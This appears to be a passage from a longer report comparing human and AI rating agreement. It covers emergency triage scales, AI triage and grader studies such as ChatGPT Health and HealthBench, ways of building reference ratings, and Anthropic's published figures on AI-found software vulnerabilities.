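1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment immediately? If so, the patient is level 1. The criteria of the ESI Triage Research Team (2004) include having no pulse, not breathing, being unresponsive and having a blood oxygen saturation below 90%.
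2. Is it unsafe for the patient to wait? Patients at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain or distress are level 2. Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues (2005), in *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4*, describe a high-risk patient as one to whom the nurse would give the last open bed. Pain can count as severe because of what the nurse observes, because the patient rates it at least 7 out of 10, or both.
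3. How many types of resource will the patient need? A patient who needs none is level 5, and one who needs a single type is level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more types, are any vital signs in the "danger zone"? If so, the nurse considers moving the patient up to level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

Resources include laboratory tests, scans, intravenous fluids and injected drugs. Three different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, splints and crutches don't count. *Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index* explains that the nurse has to use experience with similar patients to predict what the doctor will order.

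In an invented example, a 50-year-old man's side has hurt since the morning. He rates the pain 7 out of 10, but he is chatting with his wife and his vital signs are normal. Nurse A goes by his rating, counts the pain as severe and chooses level 2. Nurse B thinks he looks comfortable and wouldn't give him the last bed. She expects the doctor to order a blood test and a CT scan, which count as two types of resource, so she chooses level 3. Both nurses can defend their choice from the instructions. In a hospital where doctors seldom scan such patients, Nurse B might expect only a blood test and some tablets, and would then choose level 4.

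The urgency level a clinician assigns affects how long the patient may wait. A level 2 patient should see a clinician within 10 minutes, while levels 3 to 5 have no set time limit, according to *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025).

Other scales require different judgments. Nurses who use the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale consider the type and severity of a patient's symptoms but not the resources needed. The Manchester Triage System has about 50 flowcharts for different complaints. The Australasian Triage Scale sets a maximum wait for each level, from no wait at level 1 to two hours at level 5.

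### What the meta-analyses found

Three meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies into a pooled estimate, examine how consistently clinicians rate urgency. *Reliability of the emergency severity index* (Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues, 2015) pooled 19 studies from six countries. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* (Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues, 2020) covered 13 studies of children. *Do physicians and nurses agree on triage levels in the emergency department?* (Pishbin, Ebrahimi and Mirhaghi, 2019) looked at pairs of one nurse and one physician. The three share authors and methods, so they do not independently confirm each other.

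| Scale and patients | Studies | Pooled coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI, all ages | 19 | 0.791 | 0.787–0.795 |
| Australasian scale, all ages | 6 | 0.428 | 0.340–0.509 |
| Several scales, nurse with physician | 12 | 0.756 | 0.659–0.828 |
| Several scales, children | 13 | 0.727 | 0.650–0.790 |
| ESI, children | 5 | 0.810 | 0.711–0.877 |
| Manchester system, children | 1 | 0.755 | 0.522–0.883 |
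| Canadian scale, children | 3 | 0.571 | 0.372–0.720 |
| Australasian scale, children | 3 | 0.25 | 0.202–0.297 |

*The Australasian Triage Scale Level 5 Criteria may need to be revised* (Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi, 2017) cites a slightly lower pooled figure for the Australasian scale, 0.390. It suggests that raters disagree partly because a stable patient with a clear airway and normal consciousness can meet the criteria for both level 4 and level 5. The review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* describes a study in which 31 nurses used the scale to rate ten written cases. Agreement was 79% for level 3 but only 38.7% for level 5. In *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), however, 12 nurses in a Chinese hospital used the scale on 254 patients and reached good agreement, with a weighted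 kappa of 0.731.

The pooled numbers are less exact than they look. Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted plain kappas, weighted kappas and ordinary correlations, which measure different things. If one nurse rated every patient exactly one level more urgent than another nurse did, their ratings would correlate perfectly even though they never agreed. The team estimated that 99% of the variation between results in the children's studies came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Just two studies raised the pooled ESI figure for children from 0.672 to 0.787.

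The interval for the ESI at all ages is only 0.008 wide, which is suspiciously narrow because Mirhaghi and colleagues say they allowed for differences between studies. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed for such differences in the children's studies, their interval was 0.136 wide, compared with 0.012 when they assumed that all the studies were measuring the same underlying value. A hospital can't conclude from the ESI interval that its own nurses would score close to 0.79.

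### Why coefficients for the same scale differ

Studies of the Canadian scale have produced coefficients from 0.40 to 0.91. The highest comes from Worster, Gilboy and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*. *Inter observer agreement using the Canadian Emergency Department* reports on 20 emergency care providers using the scale for the first time. Howlett and Atkinson (2012), in *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*, compared the levels patients received in routine care with those a trained nurse later assigned from their charts.

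| Raters and cases | Coefficient | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five experienced nurses, 200 written cases | 0.91 (quadratic weights) | 37% to 52.5%, depending on the pair |
| Twenty first-time users, 41 written cases | 0.77 (quadratic weights) | 63.4% with the most common answer |
| Routine triage and a trained reviewer, 5,929 charts | 0.60 (kappa) | About 85% |
| Nurses using a computerised version, 569 patients | 0.40 (plain kappa) | Not given |

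Among the three studies that report both figures, those with higher exact agreement have lower coefficients. The agreement figures aren't fully comparable either, since matching the most common answer is easier than matching a randomly chosen colleague. Still, the five experienced nurses had the highest coefficient even though they agreed least often, so the coefficients alone would mislead a reader about which group agreed most often.

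Weighting explains part of this, because quadratic weights count one-level differences lightly and the first-time users were within one level of the most common answer 94.9% of the time. Worster and colleagues consider such differences minor. Ebrahimi and colleagues prefer plain kappa because an error of one level may endanger the life of a critically ill patient. Their objection is sound for levels 2 and 3, where one level can separate a 10-minute limit from an open-ended wait. In the children's studies, the pooled figure was only slightly higher with weights (0.736) than without (0.689), but the two figures come from partly different studies, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights.

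It is less clear whether clinicians agree more about live patients or written cases. A written case gives every rater the same facts, while a live patient offers extra clues but may change between assessments. *Triage Tool Inter-rater Reliability* (Worster, Sardo and colleagues, 2007) tested both, and Ebrahimi and colleagues quote its results as 0.9 for live patients and 0.76 for written cases. Pishbin and colleagues also found higher agreement on live cases. In the children's studies, however, agreement was higher for written cases (0.740) than for live patients (0.709).

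Profession seems to matter less than specialist knowledge of the scale. In the children's studies, pairs of nurses scored 0.747 and pairs of physicians 0.782, with wide, overlapping intervals. *Emergency Severity index* (Mirhaghi, 2015) reports kappas of 0.54 among nurses, 0.45 among physicians and 0.81 among experts. The experts' lead looks smaller in percentage agreement, which was 79% for nurses, 71% for physicians and 85% for experts.

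Researchers often train their raters for the study or choose them for their experience, so the results may not carry over to whoever is on duty. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* rated nine of the ten reliability studies it included as low quality, mainly because they gave too little evidence that their patients and nurses were typical.

Some disagreement also comes from lasting differences between individual nurses. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* estimated how serious a case had to be before each telephone triage nurse would rate it "at least yellow" instead of green or lower. Those thresholds were closely related to the nurses' actual ratings over a year. A department could correct for such differences with feedback, but feedback would not help much with the random variation that seems to cause most of the disagreement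 over CVSS scores.

### Ten nurses and 200 patients

A second researcher reached a very different conclusion from the same ratings that Worster and colleagues analyzed. The ten triage nurses in the study came from four Canadian emergency departments and were all experienced with the Canadian scale. Five, chosen at random, had three hours of training in the ESI, and the other five had a three-hour refresher on the Canadian scale. Each nurse then rated the same 200 written cases, drawn from real patients, without seeing anyone else's ratings. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.89 for the ESI and 0.91 for the Canadian scale, both "almost perfect" in Landis and Koch's terms.

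Yarnold, whose reanalysis lowered the verdict to "moderate", compared the nurses in pairs. On the Canadian scale, the two nurses in a pair chose the same level for 47% of cases, on average across the ten pairs. On the ESI, the four most consistent pairs agreed on 58% to 62% of cases. The ratings of the other six ESI pairs did not fit the assumption that both nurses used the five levels in the same way. Two nurses in particular differed from their colleagues over levels 1 and 2, where mistakes are most dangerous.

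Yarnold's preferred measure runs from 0 for chance agreement to 100 for perfect agreement. The pairs scored between 29 and 60 on the ESI and between 23 and 54 on the Canadian scale. This measure also has a weakness, because it gives every level equal weight however few patients are in it. According to Worster and colleagues, only one of the 200 cases was level 1. If a nurse put just one patient in level 1, a disagreement about that patient could lower the pair's score by 25 points. Yarnold helped develop the method and published the reanalysis in his own company's journal.

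The plain percentages don't depend on that method, though, and they are hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.91. If the nurses using the Canadian scale had spread their ratings evenly over all five levels and never differed by more than one level, 47% exact agreement would give a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.87. An even spread over levels 2 to 5, which is closer to the actual mix of cases, would give 0.79. Larger disagreements would lower both figures.

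One possible explanation is that the published coefficients describe the average of five nurses' scores, which is more reliable than one nurse's score. If so, the reliability of a single nurse's scores would be about 0.67 by the standard formula for averaged ratings. That number is more useful to a hospital, where one nurse usually triages each patient.

### How often the level is right

*Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index* (Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues, 2018) measured how well nurses agreed with each other and with an official answer key. In the study, 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, all trained in the index, rated a standard set of written cases. Their agreement with each other was 0.730 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that can handle many raters. This is about as high as the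 pooled figures in the meta-analyses, but the nurses chose the official level only 59.2% of the time.

The nurses' ratings were correct 76.4% of the time for medium-urgency cases, 54% for low-urgency cases and 44.1% for high-urgency cases. More experienced nurses were no more accurate, and experience also made little difference among CVSS users. The answer key is itself expert opinion, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. One author owned a company that was developing triage software, and so had an interest in finding that nurses perform badly.

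Researchers can check urgency ratings against patient outcomes, which don't depend on another person's reading of the same case. No outcome measures urgency exactly, so they use stand-ins such as death in the emergency department or admission to intensive care. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of this kind, covering 33 triage systems. Depending on the study, nurses had assigned high-urgency levels to between 58% and 88% of the adults who went on to intensive care, and to between 71% and 93% of the children who did. Among adults who went home, between 64% and 98% had received a low-urgency level. The results varied too much for a meaningful average, and two thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

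Wandl and colleagues calculated averages for the ESI from 27 studies with 510,777 patients. On average, nurses had given a high-urgency level to about 82% of the patients who soon died and to a similar share of those who went to intensive care. Results from individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%.

These stand-ins can understate or overstate urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes but go home the same day, while a patient with a slowly worsening illness may go to intensive care without having needed to be seen ahead of others. A high triage level can also affect the outcome by influencing how doctors treat the patient.

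The largest study, by Sax and colleagues, used a more detailed standard. It covered 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. A computer program compared each patient's triage level with the treatment and resources recorded afterwards. It classed 32.2% of the visits as mistriaged, with 28.9% rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

The 3.3% is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, and missed about a third. This is worse than the average Wandl and colleagues found in their review. The studies defined critical illness differently, and most of those in the review were in academic hospitals, while Sax and colleagues studied community hospitals.

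The larger figure, for patients rated too urgent, probably overstates the nurses' errors. The program counted any level 2 patient who used fewer than two types of resource as overtriaged, even though nurses using the ESI assign level 2 based on risk and distress, not resources. If the man with pain in his side had received level 2 and then needed only a blood test and tablets, the program would have marked Nurse A wrong for a decision the instructions allow. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their records captured pain and distress poorly.

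Some patients whose urgency was rated too low may also have become sicker after triage. Nearly 12,000 of them received concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Many of these patients were taking diabetes drugs that can cause it, so their blood sugar could have fallen while they waited. The team suggests that a more urgent rating might have led to earlier checks, so the original rating could still have been poor.

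Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's verdicts agreed with it 96% of the time. However, they belonged to the team that had written the program's definitions, and they had already reviewed more than 400 records while refining those definitions. Outside clinicians might have agreed with it less often.

Some errors follow a pattern that many nurses may share, and a second nurse's rating would not expose shared errors. After adjusting for other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be given too low an urgency level.

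All of these visits took place under version 4 of the ESI. In 2023 the Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the ESI, released a new handbook and course to reduce misinterpretation (*ENA Updates Emergency Severity Index Resources to Improve Patient Triage*, 2023). The California results can't show whether these changes helped.

### Comparing triage with vulnerability scoring

Both CVSS and the ESI combine fixed rules with judgment. CVSS analysts choose the eight ratings that go into a set formula, while ESI nurses answer questions in a set order, using a set definition of a resource, but must judge who is at high risk and what the doctor will order. Medicine has better evidence for checking its ratings later, because hospitals record what happened to their patients. Security researchers learn of attacks on only some flaws, and a severe flaw may escape attack because its maintainers fixed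 it in time. The coefficients can't show which profession is more consistent, because the CVSS survey's 0.09 is an unweighted kappa for eight mostly contentious flaws and the Canadian scale's 0.91 is a quadratically weighted kappa for 200 ordinary emergency cases. Exact agreement was similar, at 41% for pairs of CVSS users choosing a severity band and 47% for pairs of nurses choosing a triage level on the Canadian scale.

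## Comparing AI ratings with those of independent experts

When experts rate cases without seeing the AI's ratings, anchoring can't explain why the two agree. Most studies of AI triage work this way, comparing physicians' urgency ratings with a language model's ratings of the same cases. Blind rating doesn't remove the experts' own inconsistency, however. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls it safer than asking people to correct an AI's scores, but warns that raters who interpret the scoring guide differently will still reach different judgments.

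### The expert–expert baseline

To judge how well an AI agrees with an expert, an evaluator needs to know how often experts agree with each other on the same cases. Suppose an AI matches a physician's rating for 70% of patients. That is poor if a second physician would match the first for 95% of them, but at least as good as a colleague's agreement if the second physician would match only 65%. The cases need to be the same because agreement varies so much with the mix of cases.

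*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares ratings from two AI models, and from nurses as a human baseline, with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 children on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI).

| Rater | Same level as the physician | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 0.69 |
| Nurses | 53.1% | 0.42 |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 0.31 |

ChatGPT 4o differed from the physician on almost one child in four, and the nurses differed from the physician on almost half. Without the nurses for comparison, ChatGPT 4o's result would look poor. But nurses and physicians may have different habits, so a second physician might have matched the first more often than the nurses did.

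A much larger study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven models' ratings with the triage levels physicians assigned in 39,375 emergency visits. Quadratically weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 for the instant version of GPT-5 to 0.47 for DeepSeek, and all the models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians had. These values are well below the pooled 0.79 for human users of the ESI, but that figure comes from other hospitals and patients. The models were also given only records, whereas the physicians saw the patients in person. A second physician working from the same records would have been a fairer comparison.

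The expert baseline must also use the same kind of reference standard as the AI's score. Suppose that an AI and several experts are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Two of the experts would agree on 68% of cases, but the AI would match the majority vote of three experts on about 74%, because the vote contains fewer errors than one expert's ratings. An evaluator who compared the 74% with the 68% would wrongly conclude that the AI was more accurate than the experts.

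Some researchers check the reference standard before they use it. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used the triage level a nurse had assigned as its reference. Two emergency physicians re-rated 50 of the cases without seeing the nurses' or the models' ratings, and a third settled their differences. This is good practice, but 50 cases give only a rough estimate of how often the nurses and physicians agree. If they had agreed on 80% of the cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

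### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing whether it tells people correctly how soon to seek care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood tests and another with only symptoms and history. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960 answers. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters:

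- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

To set the correct answers, one author compiled guidelines from 56 professional societies. Three physicians on the team, including that author, then rated every vignette independently before resolving their disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.90. They gave half of the vignettes a single correct level and the other half two adjacent levels, either of which counted as correct. Physicians who share guidelines and can give a range when unsure will agree more than physicians in an ordinary emergency department, so 0.90 is not a good estimate of how much clinicians in general would agree on these cases.

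In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), the figure news coverage focused on. All 64 responses concerned two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. In the published reviews, the same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants mostly didn't change the answer, so the 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests.

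The headline error rate depends heavily on one reference rating. If the three physicians had accepted either C or D for the asthma patient, only the 32 ketoacidosis responses would have counted as emergencies, and the error rate would have been 16%. They accepted either answer for 24 other vignettes, including appendicitis and internal bleeding. ChatGPT Health scored 99.5% on those, but because either answer counted as correct, that score can't show how often it would send somebody with appendicitis to hospital.

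The test has no human baseline because no separate group of clinicians took it. As a very rough comparison, the trained nurses studied by Mistry and colleagues chose the official level for 44.1% of high-urgency written cases, and ChatGPT Health did so for 48.4% of its emergency responses. We can't use these figures to rank the chatbot against nurses, because the cases and scales were different and the nurses could also be marked wrong for confusing the top two levels.

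OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the basic variant of all 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied how the patient described the problem and how the model had to answer. The table gives the results for the four emergency vignettes.

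| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own words | One letter | 21% |

When answering in free text, the models often gave conditional advice. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case told the patient to check their glucose, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. Two AI judges assigned each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, and they often scored this kind of advice as C. The team concluded that much of the error rate comes from the test's format, but acknowledged that they couldn't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

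A physician on the team also checked 24 of the free-text answers, deliberately including many hard cases. For 15 of them, the physician's label had fallen outside the reference range or differed from both AI judges. When the physician reviewed these 15 again, the level they thought was right matched the reference in only six. The physician also didn't think D was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. This suggests that the original team members agreed with each other more than outsiders would agree with them, but one physician's view of a few selected cases is a weak reason to overrule three colleagues who had consulted the guidelines.

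The reply doesn't rule out a fault in ChatGPT Health, though. The patient in the asthma vignette with measurements had low oxygen, slightly raised carbon dioxide, and a peak flow about 60% of their best. Ramaswamy and colleagues took these as signs of impending respiratory failure. With the original prompt, the six other models sent this patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in only three of its 16 variants.

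### HealthBench and its automated grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the benchmark contains about 48,000 scoring criteria and 5,000 conversations developed with 262 physicians. Another model, GPT-4.1, grades whether an answer meets each criterion, so OpenAI had to show that its grading resembles that of physicians.

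The company published a set of physician labels for that purpose, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses them in detail. The set contains 60,896 labels from 186 physicians, who judged whether answers met one of 34 criteria. Two to five physicians judged each of the 29,511 cases, and 94% of cases had exactly two. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

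The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases. The observed agreement, on more than three quarters of cases, therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.37, if one treats every case as having two raters.

OpenAI used a different measure, macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the grader's uses that agreed with the physician and the share of the physician's uses that the grader matched. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Two physicians who each mark 77% of cases as met and disagree on 22.5% would score about 0.85 on "met", 0.51 on "not met" and 0.68 overall.

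GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Physicians score about the same against one another, so a score of 1 is not a realistic standard. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI found agreement of 55% to 75% both among physicians and between physicians and the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, and scored each physician against the other physicians on the same case. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672.

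An AI grader can beat this baseline without having better medical judgment than a physician. Tired or distracted people make occasional slips that lower their agreement with colleagues, while a machine may apply the same standard throughout. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest this explanation for the results of another study, in which the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for a panel of AI judges and 0.43 for clinicians.

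Two graders can also match physicians about equally well and still give very different test results. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade the model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, the score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. The two graders may make a similar number of mistakes, but one may be more lenient and so give higher scores. The physicians' labels also cover only 34 criteria, so they don't measure how well either grader handles the thousands of others.

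Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreement. Differences in individual physicians' strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in labels. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. Even so, these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician labelled the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest came from individual physicians being inconsistent.

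### Turning several opinions into one reference rating

Suppose five physicians rate the same patient without conferring. Three choose "urgent" and two choose "can wait". An AI also chooses "can wait".

Suppose three of five physicians rate a patient "urgent", while the other two and the AI choose "can wait". Under a majority vote, the reference rating is "urgent", so the evaluator marks the AI wrong, just as if all five physicians had disagreed with it. But the AI agrees with two of the five physicians, or 40%. The physicians agree with each other at the same rate, since four of the ten possible pairs match (three on "urgent" and one on "can wait").

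Physicians get an advantage if the evaluator scores them against a majority that includes their own vote. If three of five physicians chose "urgent" and two chose "can wait", the evaluator would count those three as correct. If the evaluator instead compared each physician with the other four, none would match a majority, because those who chose "urgent" would find the others split two to two, and those who chose "can wait" would find the others three to one against them.

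The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all physicians would call a patient urgent, about 32% of randomly chosen panels of five would have a majority for "can wait", and those panels would mark an AI answer of "can wait" as correct. Keeping only the majority vote discards the size of the split, which is the only indication that another panel could easily have reached the opposite rating.

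Panels can also discuss a case until they agree. Discussion can correct a mistake that a vote would preserve, such as when only one of five physicians has noticed a dangerous drug interaction. But it hides the original split, and the final rating looks unanimous even if two members gave way to a senior colleague. Asking a third physician to settle disagreements between two others costs less, but then one person's opinion decides every disputed case. Evaluators can preserve much of the information about disagreement by publishing the ratings that panel members gave before they talked.

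A statistical model can weight the votes instead. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, estimates each rater's error rate from the pattern of agreement across many cases. Suppose it estimates that the two physicians who chose "can wait" are right 90% of the time and the other three only 60%. If their mistakes are independent and both ratings are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "can wait" are (0.9/0.1)² to (0.6/0.4)³, or 81 to 3.4. The model would therefore give "can wait" a 96% probability, despite the majority vote. This works well if some raters are careless. But the model treats every lasting difference of opinion as error, so it may give less weight to a physician who is consistently more cautious than colleagues, even when the caution is reasonable.

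### When more than one rating is correct

All of these methods produce one correct rating per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that some items have more than one correct rating. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it several ratings, either because information is missing or because the criteria are vague. Unlike ordinary disagreement, this can occur with a single rater, who may find two answers acceptable but pick one because the form allows only one.

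The team recommends asking raters for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable, because a single forced choice can't reveal these sets. In the example above, three physicians may be sure that the patient is urgent and two may be sure that the patient can wait. Or one may be sure of "urgent" while the other four find both ratings acceptable and split evenly between them. Both situations produce a three-two vote, but two physicians would accept the AI's answer in the first and four would in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices unless the rating form includes instructions for choosing when more than one rating seems reasonable.

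Forcing physicians to give one answer can change which system looks best. In an invented test of 100 patients, 60 are clear-cut and 40 are borderline. Physicians consider both ratings acceptable for the borderline patients but choose "urgent" when they have to pick one.

| | Clear-cut patients | Borderline patients | Score with one answer allowed | Score with both answers allowed for borderline patients |
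|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 of 60 right | Always "urgent" | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 60 of 60 right | Always "can wait" | 60% | 100% |

When only the physicians' chosen answer counts as correct, System A scores 30 points higher than System B, even though System A makes ten mistakes that every physician would recognise and System B makes none. System A scores higher because it chooses between equally good answers the way physicians do.

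Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether comments are toxic and whether summaries are accurate, with nine commercial models as judges. The judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by their own method. In an earlier version of the study, which used eight models, Mistral Small ranked first on the toxicity task when compared with response sets but seventh when compared with forced choices.

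These results show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does in practice, because the human response sets were simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the team assumed various probabilities that someone who rejected a label when forced to choose would also have accepted it. Each simulation used a single probability for all items in a task. When that probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best standard measure did nearly as well as the new one. None of the tasks was clinical, so how often physicians consider two urgency levels acceptable is still unknown. A research team could find out by collecting both forced choices and response sets for only some of its cases. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the new measure's benefit.

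### Decisions still need one answer

One objection to accepting more than one answer as correct is that people can act on only one. A triage nurse has to choose between sending a patient to hospital tonight and having them wait until Thursday, and a maintainer has to decide which flaw to fix first. An AI answer that is defensible but unhelpful may still do harm, and a generous reference standard can hide this. For example, ChatGPT Health scored 99.5% on vignettes where triage levels C and D both counted as correct.

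Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that users need a single decision, but want them to choose the rule for reaching it. Their method records how many raters consider each answer reasonable and then applies a threshold that suits the purpose. A hospital worried about missing emergencies might treat a patient as urgent if at least 30% of physicians would accept that rating. The AI would then be wrong in both versions of the three–two vote, because at least 60% of the physicians accept "urgent". A hospital short of beds might let a patient wait if at least half of its physicians would accept waiting. The AI would then be wrong if two physicians were sure that the patient could wait and three were sure that the patient could not, but right if four of the five found both answers acceptable.

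Raters take longer to list every acceptable answer than to choose one, and someone has to justify the threshold for accepting an answer. Physicians who must choose one answer also need a rule for borderline cases, but each applies their own, and the evaluator never sees it. In some borderline cases, the best response is to get more information. If physicians can't agree because the description omits a blood glucose reading, asking the patient to take one will help more than any voting rule.

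## What the published record of AI-found vulnerabilities shows

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, hires outside security firms to check the findings, and publishes running totals. It also publishes a table comparing Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings match 88% of the time, more than twice as often as those of two CVSS users in the survey by Wunder and colleagues. But the table leaves out more than two thirds of the findings the firms reviewed, and other figures from the same programme show much more disagreement.

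### From candidate to maintainer

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search worked in April 2026. An agent running Claude Mythos Preview received a program's source code and an instruction to find a vulnerability. It read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report if it found a flaw. Another agent then judged whether the flaw was "real and interesting", to weed out bugs that affect almost nobody. Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the model's judgments partly determined which findings people checked.

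Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate. One of six security firms tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. The dashboard gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by a firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by a firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
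| Reported to maintainers without a firm's review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one in six candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had reached maintainers after a firm's review, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. Almost two thirds of the reports maintainers received had no outside check, so maintainers had to validate those themselves.

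The backlog of unreviewed candidates is growing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews on 8 October. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. The new service sends projects the model's reports before any person has looked at them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes this as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports.

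Unreviewed reports can waste maintainers' time even when the flaws are real. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic said in October that maintainers who wanted reports in bulk had received nearly 5,000 unreviewed ones. In November, the total was 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings. By then, 1,654 entries in its disclosure ledger, a list of findings it has reported or plans to report, were labeled "duplicate". If most of these were unreviewed reports, as the drop in the total suggests, about a third of the nearly 5,000 described a flaw that another report already covered.

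### What the 94.2% measures

The confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may also have got some findings wrong. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

A confirmed flaw may also be minor. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues report that every one was real. The security company Intel 471 reports that 22 of the 112 bugs received CVE identifiers and that 14 of the 112, or one in eight, were of high severity.

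The 94.2% rate also doesn't describe the candidates that nobody has reviewed. In May, Claude had rated 27% of all its candidates high or critical, compared with roughly nine in ten of those that people had reviewed. Help Net Security reported that Echo, a software supply chain company, cautioned that the true positive rate at that time might show only how good the best candidates were. The same caution applies to the November rate because Anthropic still prioritizes severe findings. If only half of the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed were real, the rate for all candidates would be 57%.

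The true positive rate has risen since May, as the dashboard that Anthropic published then and the August figures from EconoTimes show.

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reviewed but not confirmed | 174 | 432 | 367 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

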